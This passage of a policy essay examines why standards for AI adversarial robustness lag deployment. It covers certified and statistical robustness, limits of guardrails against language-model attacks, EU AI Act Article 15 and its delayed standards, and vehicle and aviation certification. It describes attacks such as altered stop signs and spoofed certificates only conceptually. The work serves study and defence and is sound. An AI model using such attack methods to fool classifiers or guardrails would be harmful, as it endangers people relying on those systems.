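*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) improved greatly on these results by adding adversarial examples to the training. But *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that, for methods that use only the shares of the vote, the largest useful ℓ∞ guarantee shrinks as the number of values in a picture grows. By the paper's formula, the limit for a picture with 150,528 values is about 14 times lower than for a grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels.

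Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the tester has to estimate it. The model must give the same answer on about 300 noisy copies of a picture before the tester can be 95% confident that pA is at least 0.99. A car that certified 30 pictures a second this way would have to run its model 9,000 times a second, although it could do many of the runs in parallel.

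### What a certificate leaves open

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate does not mean a system is secure, although a buyer may think it does. They argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security.

Their main objection is that a certificate, like a formal proof, can hold for a wrong answer, because it measures the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. Suppose an attacker alters a STOP sign so heavily that the model reads it as a speed limit. If the model also reads the noisy copies as a speed limit, the wrong answer gets a valid certificate. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack of this kind, in which Ghiasi and colleagues obtained a "spoofed" certificate by making changes that were too large for the guarantee to cover but hard for people to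 see.

This objection is stronger for a system in use than for one being tested before sale. In a laboratory, the tester knows what each picture shows and can count only the correct answers, as Cohen and colleagues did. A car on the road doesn't have the right answer, so it can't use a certificate to tell a genuine sign from an altered one.

Cullen and colleagues also point out that a guarantee under one norm may be much weaker under another, and that the usual guarantees are unlikely to cover a rotated or shifted picture. Certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, so the researchers recommend restricting access to trusted users. A regulator could still publish the share of certified answers without revealing individual certificates.

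Partial protection can be better than none, and Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates can improve security. But they expect the word "guarantee" to lead some users to neglect other measures, though they don't test this prediction. A standard could reduce this risk by requiring makers to state the norm, the radius and the excluded attacks next to every claim of certified robustness.

### Random tests and deliberate attacks

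Where a proof is impossible, makers can test a system many times and estimate how often it fails. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% shows that after n trials without a failure, makers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

The rule applies only to failures that occur at random, as the trials do. Random noise hardly affects the stop sign, so a tester could run a billion random trials without a failure and correctly report a failure rate below three in a billion. An attacker who knew the model could still fool it on the first attempt.

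*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage statistical certificate for AI systems. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the conditions in which the system must work. The developer then shows that the system stays below that rate. The draft ISO/IEC standard on statistical tests lets the developer set its own threshold, whereas this proposal would leave the decision about acceptable risk to a public authority, which is a more appropriate body to make it. An outside laboratory could also repeat the test, because the test doesn't require access to the model's internals.

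To measure the failure rate, the tester makes random changes to a picture and records the model's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. If these values follow a normal curve, or can be transformed to follow one, the tester uses the curve to estimate how often the model would give a wrong answer. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin for statistical error.

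Levy and Perl apply the idea to an automatic emergency brake that has to detect pedestrians. They borrow aviation's limit of one failure per billion operating hours and divide it between glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the camera, weighting each condition by how often the car meets it. They present the case as a proof of concept and don't report a measured failure rate for a real brake.

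A limit that strict is difficult to verify. Levy and Perl calculate the statistical margin with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes few assumptions but needs many samples. Estimating a failure rate to within one in a billion, with 99% confidence, would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. At a million samples a second, the test would last about 73,000 years. If the system never failed, the simpler rule for failure-free trials would need only 4.6 billion samples, but they would have to represent real driving. The limit is per hour, and a camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour, so the acceptable failure rate per picture could be far lower.

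Using a normal curve reduces the number of samples needed but adds uncertainty. In earlier tests on small networks, the method's estimates were within 1% of exact calculations. That is good evidence that the estimates are accurate for fairly common failures, but little evidence that they are accurate for one-in-a-billion failures.

Levy and Perl state that the method behind the certificate models failures as natural and random, and that it makes no claim about malicious ones. They also acknowledge that random samples can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, which is what an attacker would look for. Adding stickers as a fourth condition would not solve this, because the calculation requires the frequency of each condition, and an attacker decides how often the car meets stickers.

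### Can a set of guardrails ever be complete?

The most general argument against a fixed requirement is that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block forbidden requests, can stop every attack on a language model. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist who led the writing of the agency's reference work on attacks, concludes this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026).

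The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev considers statements of the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than n". There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true of some forbidden prompts.

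Suppose a checker could prove the statement for one of them. A short program could then search all possible proofs until it found that one, and output the prompt. For a large n, this program would be much shorter than n, because writing down the number takes little space. It would then produce a prompt that no short program can produce, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore can't prove the statement, even though it is true.

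Vassilev infers that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails, but this inference is weaker than the proof. The unprovable statement concerns the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without any information about program length. A filter that blocked every prompt would stop all the harmful ones, though it would be useless. The repeated failure of published defences is better evidence that useful guardrails will let some harmful prompts through.

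The argument is also about text prompts, where an attacker can write almost anything. It doesn't rule out guarantees for a limited set of changes. The proof for the stop sign, for example, covered every change of up to 1/255.

Vassilev's practical advice does not depend on the theorem. NIST summarises it as constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have. A one-time test before sale would not achieve this, so a standard based on the advice would have to require new tests throughout a product's life.

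### Standards for risks that remain

A standard can still be useful despite these obstacles, because standards in other fields also deal with risks that nobody can eliminate. Levy and Perl give several examples. Aviation authorities accept a very small chance that a critical function will fail. Society tolerates some accidents even with speed limits, in exchange for mobility. Under IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, engineers set the required level of safety before they design a system, because that level determines what evidence they will need.

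A failure rate per hour makes sense for aircraft parts because they wear out without anyone intending it. It suits deliberate attacks less well because attackers look for the weakest systems. The rate of attacks depends on who wants to attack and how easy it is, and it can rise sharply when someone publishes a new method.

Burglar-resistant safes are a closer comparison. Some carry a rating based on how long a skilled tester with specified tools needs to break in. Buyers can use the rating to compare products and decide how much protection to pay for, even though it doesn't guarantee that nobody will ever open the safe. A robustness standard could rate AI systems similarly, by stating what the testers knew, which changes they could make, how many queries and days they had, and how often they succeeded. Better attacks would make old ratings unreliable, so each rating would need an expiry date.

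## Why does the EU require robustness without a standard for it?

Like most EU product safety laws, the AI Act sets general goals and leaves the technical detail to standards. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to cope with faults and resist deliberate attacks, but the standards bodies have not finished the standards that should explain how much resistance is enough. After they missed two deadlines, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The standard on attacks may be ready by then, but the one on faults could easily be late again.

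### Faults and attacks in Article 15

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, either inside it or in its surroundings, for example through backups or fail-safe plans. The light barrier that stops a factory robot when its AI camera fails would be one such measure.

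Paragraph 5 requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Paragraph 5 applies if someone alters an X-ray to hide a tumour from a model, whereas paragraph 4 applies if the model misreads a blurred scan.

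Unlike the UN's vehicle rules, the AI Act clearly covers adversarial examples. But the phrase "unauthorised third parties" may not include attackers who have permission to use a system. For example, a clinic that alters its own photographs to get an operation approved has permission to submit photographs, so the maker of the insurer's model could argue that paragraph 5 does not cover the fraud.

Neither paragraph contains a number, so the maker has to decide what is "appropriate" for its product, and whoever checks the product has to decide whether to agree.

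Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to every safety-critical product. An AI system can be high-risk because it has a sensitive use that the Act lists, such as recruitment, or because it is part of a regulated product. The Act lists the laws on regulated products in two sections. Makers of products covered by Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, have to comply with Article 15. Section B covers cars and aircraft, and for these the EU only has to take Article 15 into account when it writes rules for the sector. The EU's most explicit requirement to resist adversarial examples therefore doesn't directly bind a carmaker whose camera misreads a STOP sign.

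### From a legal duty to a harmonised standard

The EU has divided the work between laws and standards this way since 1985, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, and experts appointed through national standards bodies draft it. The Commission then checks whether the standard satisfies the law and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal.

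A standard brings the presumption of conformity only once it is cited, and this presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, according to a European Commission guide. A maker of X-ray software that followed a cited standard could point to it, and an authority with doubts would have to show that the software was not robust enough. Without a cited standard, the maker has to make its own case that it tested against the right attacks and chose an acceptable error rate.

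An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the law. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas and listed robustness and cybersecurity separately. A maker who wants the presumption of conformity for all of paragraphs 4 and 5 will therefore probably need at least two standards.

The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards requires that a standard leave no room for arbitrary choices, that its tests be reproducible, and that its requirements concern the product rather than the maker's competence or resources. These criteria suit a test of electrical insulation better than a test of adversarial robustness. If a standard lets each maker choose the attacks, the Commission may object that the choice is arbitrary, but a fixed set of attacks may miss the most revealing ones.

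### Two missed deadlines and a shortcut

JTC 21, a committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is responsible for drafting the standards. The Commission sent its request in May 2023, before legislators had agreed on the final text of the AI Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

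JTC 21 missed the April deadline. The Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, but the committee missed that deadline too, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The Commission considered whether ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems, could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. Using it could have saved time, but the Commission concluded that the standard and the article differed too much in their aims and in the meaning of "risk", so JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

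In October 2025, the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee could also publish a draft without the usual formal vote if it did well in the public enquiry, when national bodies and other interested parties comment on it. At a meeting the following month, the committee presented a calendar with strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

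One objection to this shortcut is that it postpones corrections. When the committee skips the formal vote, it leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Suppose a university laboratory points out that a draft lets makers test with weak attacks alone. The first version could keep that flaw, and if the Commission cited that version, makers who tested only with weak attacks would have the presumption of conformity until a better version replaced it.

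The shortcut also gives more influence to a few people in a process that critics already considered unbalanced. Nine months earlier, *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, had argued that large technology companies dominated the work and were producing permissive standards. CEN-CENELEC anticipated such concerns, describing the measures as temporary and pointing out that the working groups would still see each draft and that the public enquiry would remain open to everyone. But people who comment on a finished text usually have less influence than those who wrote it.

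EN 18286, the new standard on quality management, was completed first. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. European Parliament Research reports that it became the first published harmonised standard for the AI Act in October 2026, but Portail Qualité had already listed it as a published European standard in July. The October date probably refers to its citation in the Official Journal.

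EN 18286 supports Article 17, so following it does not create a presumption that a product satisfies Article 15. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company can follow the standard and still have a model that is easy to fool.

### The draft standard on attacks

The draft standard that matters most for adversarial robustness is prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. Its stated aim is to support paragraph 5 of Article 15, and its scope repeats that paragraph's list of attacks almost word for word. DIN dates the start of the project to November 2024. The draft went to public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months later than planned, and in Germany the enquiry lasted until 15 July, according to DIN. It was still a draft on 21 October, when European Parliament Research listed every standard except EN 18286 as in development. In June, publication was forecast for 12 January 2027,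 just after CEN-CENELEC's target.

The draft sets out a sequence of work. The maker

- describes the system, its surroundings and the assets that need protection
- identifies the vulnerabilities and the threats that could exploit them
- decides which risks are relevant
- chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each kind of attack
- tests the system and documents the results.

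The testing chapter has headings for choosing relevant attacks, designing and running tests, stating what the attacker is assumed to know, red-team tests, events in a system's life that trigger testing, and acceptance criteria. The document comes closer than any other in the European programme to combining a threat model, a test method and a pass mark.

These passages are short, which suggests that they are general. According to the table of contents, adversarial testing takes up less than two pages, and the acceptance criteria share one page with four other headings. The draft applies to every type of high-risk system, from recruitment software to medical scanners, and passages this short could hardly give a suitable error rate for each. The draft more likely sets out how makers should choose and justify their own criteria, as the JRC expected standards to do.

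The introduction likewise promises "appropriate" resilience rather than guarantees, since nobody can eliminate every risk. If a maker cannot reasonably use a particular technique, it may choose another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility makes sense because a defence that works for images may be useless for text. But the scope also promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. Whether the finished standard can provide both flexibility and objective criteria will depend on how firmly the acceptance criteria limit the maker's choices.

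Some of the draft's definitions could also affect what makers test. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which fits faint changes to a scan better than a large sticker. Its broader definition of model evasion covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A maker who tested only small changes would satisfy the narrower definition but could miss physical attacks. The draft also defines prompt injection and has a short part on threats to generative AI.

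The definition of cybersecurity risk is also a problem, because a note taken from an information security standard refers to harm "to an organization", whereas the AI Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The introduction mentions harm to people, so the note may be a leftover that the drafters will remove. But the Commission has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 partly because of its concept of risk, and could object to this definition too.

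A finished prEN 18282 would not be enough by itself, because it relies on other standards for risk management and ordinary cybersecurity. A separate draft, prEN 18285, covers conformity assessment, the check that a product meets its legal requirements. Makers may do this check themselves for most of the sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, but a notified body checks most medical software.

### A new start for the robustness standard

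The standard for paragraph 4 has made less visible progress. An edition of Portail Qualité's overview from around November 2025 listed a draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2. By July 2026, the overview listed part 2 as covering transparency and no longer included a part on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists a separate part 5, "Robustness", with a start date of 4 August 2026 and no draft.

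That date marks the start of a new project, but JTC 21 had already been working on the subject and may be able to reuse earlier text. The entry for part 2 in DIN's catalogue (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) is easy to misread. It still has the old title "Accuracy and robustness" and announces a draft for January 2027, but its summary describes a document about transparency.

prEN 18282 took 18 months from DIN's start date to reach public enquiry, and should take about 26 months in total to reach publication. At roughly the same pace, part 5 would reach enquiry around February 2028. It would be published around October 2028, after both of the new dates for high-risk systems. Reusing earlier text could shorten this, but the Commission would also need time to review the standard before citing it.

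The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, has better prospects. EN 18286 became a harmonised standard in October 2026, about a year after its enquiry began. If prEN 18282 takes as long, it will bring a presumption of conformity from about May 2027, seven months before the first high-risk duties apply. It could take longer, because experts disagree much more about how to test a model against attackers than about how to organise a company's records.

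A maker might then have a standard for deliberate attacks but not for faults. Having the attack standard first is better for protection against adversarial examples, but the two subjects overlap. If a monitoring system detects that a model has suddenly started misreading scans, the model's maker may not know at first whether the cause is a faulty sensor or an attack, and both may require the same backup system.

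### The postponement of July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates. Sources disagree about when legislators adopted it. European Parliament Research gives 29 May 2026, but the official text records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The regulation is dated 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

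| AI systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products in Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | 2 August 2028, under the machinery rules |
| Cars and aircraft | No direct duty under Article 15 | No direct duty under Article 15 |

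The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, officially because the AI Act and the EU's machinery regulation might overlap. Legislators had expected a deal on the omnibus in late April 2026, but disagreement about the list of regulated products delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The machinery regulation is meant to keep this protection in place for machines. The Commission has to add the high-risk requirements to it, including those of Article 15, and the new rules should apply by 2 August 2028, according to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A worker beside an AI-controlled robot could therefore get the same protection as under the original plan, one year later, if the Commission writes the rules in time and keeps the duty to resist attacks as strong as it is in paragraph 5.

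The omnibus could also narrow the robustness duty by revising the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside many products is high-risk. According to the regulation's explanatory introduction, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not count. A lift camera would have a safety function if it stops the doors from closing on people, but not if it only shortens waiting times. Because the provider determines the intended purpose, authorities will have to watch for products that are described as conveniences but used for safety.

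The Commission can also limit particular AI Act requirements for products in Section A if other EU law already provides equivalent protection. For medical devices, it would have to decide whether a general duty to develop software according to the state of the art protects patients as well as the AI Act's duty, which explicitly includes adversarial examples. This condition should prevent a clear reduction in protection, but it is hard to apply while neither law has an agreed test.

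### Was the delay justified?

The omnibus gives two reasons for the delay: the standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements. Together, these made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. For example, a small company that makes diagnostic software might test its model against changes of 2/255, then find that the finished standard requires tests against larger changes and a red-team exercise. It would have to repeat the tests and perhaps retrain the model, which could mean another round of checks. Different assessors might also demand different evidence, so the same product could pass in one country and fail in another.

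The main argument against the delay is that harmonised standards are voluntary, so the legal duty never depended on them. A maker can already combine the existing documents and justify its own pass mark. Doing so would cost more than following a finished standard and offer less legal certainty, but it would give hospitals and authorities evidence they could examine. The AI Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Each month of delay adds products that may never have to satisfy Article 15.

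The delay also affects the incentives of those who write the standards. ETUC reports that the Commission first proposed to make the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether standards were available. Companies helping to draft the standards could then have postponed their own obligations by slowing the work. The final text avoids this problem by setting fixed dates, although companies have now seen the EU move fixed dates once.

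The argument for delay is strongest where the missing standard would give makers definite requirements. The late setup of national arrangements was also a real obstacle, because a company can't buy an assessment from a body that doesn't exist yet. The benefit of waiting is less certain for adversarial robustness. If the final version of prEN 18282 lets makers set their own acceptance criteria, they will face much of the same uncertainty in 2027 that they would have faced in 2026. The EU could have postponed only the penalties and outside checks, while still requiring makers to test for attacks and record the results. That would have spared companies most of the legal risk and given the standard's drafters data for choosing a pass mark.

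### Who may see how the standards are made?

How strict the acceptance criteria are depends partly on who writes them, and outsiders can't easily find out who does. JTC 21 does not publish its agendas or minutes, and the membership list on its internal platform doesn't show where the experts work. When participants use information from outside the official minutes, a code of conduct also forbids them to reveal each other's identity or employer without consent.

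Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and open the committee's minutes and working documents to the public. Anjinho opened an inquiry in September.

The dispute is partly about when a standard becomes law. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in March 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. In its reply, the Commission argued that these rulings apply only after the Official Journal has cited a standard. It said that a draft has no legal effect before then, and that publishing the preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN-CENELEC, which sells standards.

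In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

The two sides also disagreed about who dominates the committee. The Commission cited a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group. The Commission also argued that the work requires technical knowledge from industry, which will be the main user of the standards. These are fair points, but a headcount does not show who writes the text or has time to attend every meeting. An "independent" may also be a consultant with industry clients, which outsiders can't check without knowing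 who the clients are.

The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's case record (2026). Two days later, Anjinho still asked the Commission to make the standards organisations' work more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), but the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to comply.

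If the final standard contained a weak test for adversarial robustness, public minutes could show whether the experts had considered a stronger one and why they had rejected it. Researchers could then judge whether the reason was technical, such as excessive computing time, or commercial. Experts may speak less frankly about their own products' weaknesses if the minutes are public, but the committee could reduce this problem by publishing affiliations and decisions while keeping details of specific vulnerabilities confidential.

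### The Commission's alternative

The Commission doesn't have to wait indefinitely for JTC 21, because Article 41 of the AI Act lets it issue its own technical requirements, called common specifications. It may do so if no suitable standard has been cited in the Official Journal and, for example, the standards bodies have missed their deadline or delivered standards that don't satisfy its request. Products that follow common specifications receive the same presumption of conformity. Makers can ignore a harmonised standard somewhat more easily than common specifications, where they have to justify that their own solution is at least equivalent.

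The missed deadlines appear to meet the condition on late delivery. But the Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications "at this stage". It preferred to support JTC 21, whose standards reflect a consensus among industry and other groups, and said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

The Commission could adopt common specifications without consensus in the committee, but it would face the same technical choices about attackers, budgets and tolerable errors. It might also lack the staff to write specifications for every kind of high-risk system. It could start with a narrow one, such as a minimum adversarial test for software that reads medical images, and leave the rest to JTC 21. Guidance would be quicker, but it would bring no presumption of conformity, so a maker that followed it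 would still have to prove that its product was robust enough.

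## Why do standards usually follow deployment?

Standards usually follow deployment because most products can go on sale without them. Slow committees and scarce experts add to the delay, but aviation has both problems too, and its authorities still accept neural networks only in less critical functions. An aircraft maker has to agree with the authority on how to prove a function is safe before the aircraft can fly with it. Carmakers and medical device companies can sell their products before anyone has settled how to test their AI against attacks.

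### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a general form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily but can't predict its harms well. By the time the harms are clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early years of the car thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

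The dilemma fits adversarial robustness only in part. Researchers published attacks on deep networks in 2013, so makers could have known about the weakness early, but they had no good way to measure resistance and no idea how often anyone would attack. The dilemma fits better after a technology is in wide use. Once a large fleet of cars relies on one type of camera model, a strict requirement could mean retraining the model, repeating the tests and perhaps replacing hardware.

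Legal scholars call the growing distance between technology and regulation the "pacing problem". In a 2011 book that Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert subtitled with the term, Marchant blames the problem on the many laws that assume technology will stay much the same, and on legislatures, agencies and courts that have become slower to act. This explanation fits the AI Act's missed deadlines fairly well, but it can't explain why the gap varies so much between industries. Aviation, for example, uses the same kind of neural networks as the car industry, and its committees are no faster.

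### Nine years from the Jeep hack to a binding rule

Vehicle cybersecurity illustrates the delay. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that an attacker could take control of a Jeep Cherokee remotely. The weakness was in the car's UConnect software, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). On 24 July, TIME's *Jeep Cherokee Hack* (2015) reported that Fiat Chrysler was recalling 1.4 million vehicles for a software fix. The company knew of no injuries, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*.

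A general rule took much longer than the recall. The table follows what became UN Regulation 155.

| Step | Date | Months since the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hack and recall | July 2015 | 0 |
| WP.29 starts a task force | November 2016 | 16 |
| Task force presents a draft | September 2018 | 38 |
| WP.29 adopts the regulation | June 2020 | 59 |
| Regulation enters into force | January 2021 | 66 |
| EU applies it to new vehicle types | July 2022 | 84 |
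| EU applies it to all new vehicles | July 2024 | 108 |

The task force's start date comes from a UN official's presentation in *Security Aspects of Intelligent Vehicle System* (Guichard, 2017), and the draft's date comes from GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Recommendation on Cyber Security* (2018). The later dates come from the UN's press release, republished by Newsfile.

WP.29 took 16 months to start and 43 more to write and adopt the rule. The remaining 49 months, almost half the total, came after the governments had agreed. Carmakers need some of that time because they design vehicles years before they sell them. Some of the drafting time was also useful. The task force tried out its draft in 2019, and the British co-chair reported that the draft worked and that the lessons would go into an interpretation document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Cybersecurity/Software Updates task force update*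 (2019).

If WP.29 began work on an adversarial test for camera models in December 2026 and kept the same pace, the test would apply to all new cars in the EU from about August 2034. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single case. The Jeep hack was also not the only reason for the rule. Guichard argued for urgent action by asking what would have happened if WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware outbreak, had hit transport.

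The nine years apply only to countries that use the UN rules. The United States was not among the 53 countries that adopted the regulation, according to CLEPA's *New rules for securing cyberattacks in connected vehicles*.

### How well do the usual explanations hold up?

The best evidence that consensus takes years comes from aviation. SAE International and EUROCAE, which both write aviation standards, created a joint committee on AI in 2019. Its main project is a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. By December 2023 the committee had held 24 plenary meetings and was working on draft 5B, according to SAE Update (2024). Public consultation followed in August and September 2025. At that time the committee planned to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*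 now lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

Procedure explains only part of those seven years, because the two most important authorities also disagree about the standard. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe their positions in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) thinks the draft focuses too much on how engineers develop a model and too little on evaluating the finished one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants the standard to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, and worries that it will come too late for its own rules. A majority vote might have been quicker, but an aircraft maker would gain little from a standard that only one of the two authorities accepts.

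The evidence for a shortage of experts is mostly indirect. The United Kingdom and Germany told WP.29 in 2025 that approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing AI. EASA (2026) advises aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific to form groups that combine knowledge of safety, certification, data and cybersecurity, which suggests that many don't have such groups yet. Knowledge also spreads slowly. A US research project ran from September 2021 to September 2024, but its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, is dated June 2026 and still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems.

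Industry influences standards, but that influence doesn't always cause the delay. Experts from British and Japanese public bodies chaired the UN task force on vehicle cybersecurity, according to Shields (2017). Its participants included 16 countries, the European Commission and eight organisations, two of which, OICA and CLEPA, represent industry. The task force's rule still took 43 months to be adopted. Industry has a more prominent role in the aviation committee, whose chairs work for Airbus and Thales. EASA's rulemaking group for AI includes Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing alongside the FAA, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*.

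Aircraft makers are asking for a standard sooner. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, want the authorities to help finish ED-324 and then endorse it. Without an agreed method, their companies may have to certify the same system separately in Europe and the United States, or may be unable to sell it at all. A carmaker that already sells cars with camera models has less to gain, because a new standard could only add tests or force it to change its product. The same company might lobby for speed if it needs a standard to sell a product, but for delay if the product is already on sale. Its influence on how strict the standard is may matter more than its influence on the date.

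Another explanation is that nobody can write good rules for a technology without experience of it in use. The FAA works on this principle and wants industry "to help teach the regulator" through small first projects, in the words of a speaker in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. Waiting for experience makes sense for ordinary faults, which appear in test results and maintenance records, but it makes less sense for deliberate attacks. An altered road sign leaves little trace, so years of driving may produce no usable data on attacks. Authorities can also act on a demonstration, as in the Jeep case, where Fiat Chrysler recalled the cars without any known injury.

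Requiring approval before sale isn't enough to close the gap between standards and deployment. The law often allows companies to sell products without prior approval, including cars in the United States and general-purpose chatbots, and this is one explanation offered for the gap. But EU authorities approve car types before sale and the FDA reviews most medical AI, and neither requires a set adversarial test. The authority also has to refuse approval when no convincing method of proof exists, as aviation authorities do for the most critical functions.

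### Why neural networks don't fit aviation's software rules

To get a function approved, an aircraft maker needs a "means of compliance", which is a method the authority accepts for showing that the function meets the safety rules. For software, this is normally DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe). Engineers write down the software's requirements, trace each piece of code to a requirement, and test whether the code satisfies them. The amount of evidence they need depends on the assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D is for software whose failure would have only minor effects.

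Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that this works badly for a neural network because its behaviour comes from its training data, so much of what it does never appears in a written requirement. Engineers also can't trace individual weights to requirements. In the stop sign example, no requirement explains why one pixel value has a weight of 0.001.

The standard way to check whether tests are thorough, which is to measure how much of the code they run, also fails for neural networks. Suppose a program warns when an aircraft is below 500 feet. If all the tests take place above 500 feet, the measurement shows that the warning code never ran. In a neural network, every input passes through all the neurons, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage while leaving almost every possible input untested. Moving the model from the powerful computers used for training to the smaller ones in an aircraft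 can also change its behaviour slightly.

Authorities can still approve a neural network if they first agree on other evidence. Collins Aerospace reached such an agreement with the FAA for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its intended operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then recorded the agreed method in an "issue paper", a document for questions that existing guidance doesn't cover. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. EASA makes similar case-by-case agreements, but it initially excludes networks at levels A and B, and accepts only those whose training on labelled data ends before they go into service.

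The general rules are unfinished. The first edition of ED-324 will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI on 10 November 2025, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The agency has also drafted an extension of its technical guidance to cover reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present. It accepted comments on that draft until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

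Aviation has no pass mark for adversarial robustness either. EASA expects robustness tests, and its guidance includes resistance to small input changes, but EUROCAE is covering information security in a separate report that is also still a draft. Although nobody has yet agreed on how to test neural networks, passengers have some protection because the authorities keep these networks out of critical functions.

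### A network that engineers can check completely

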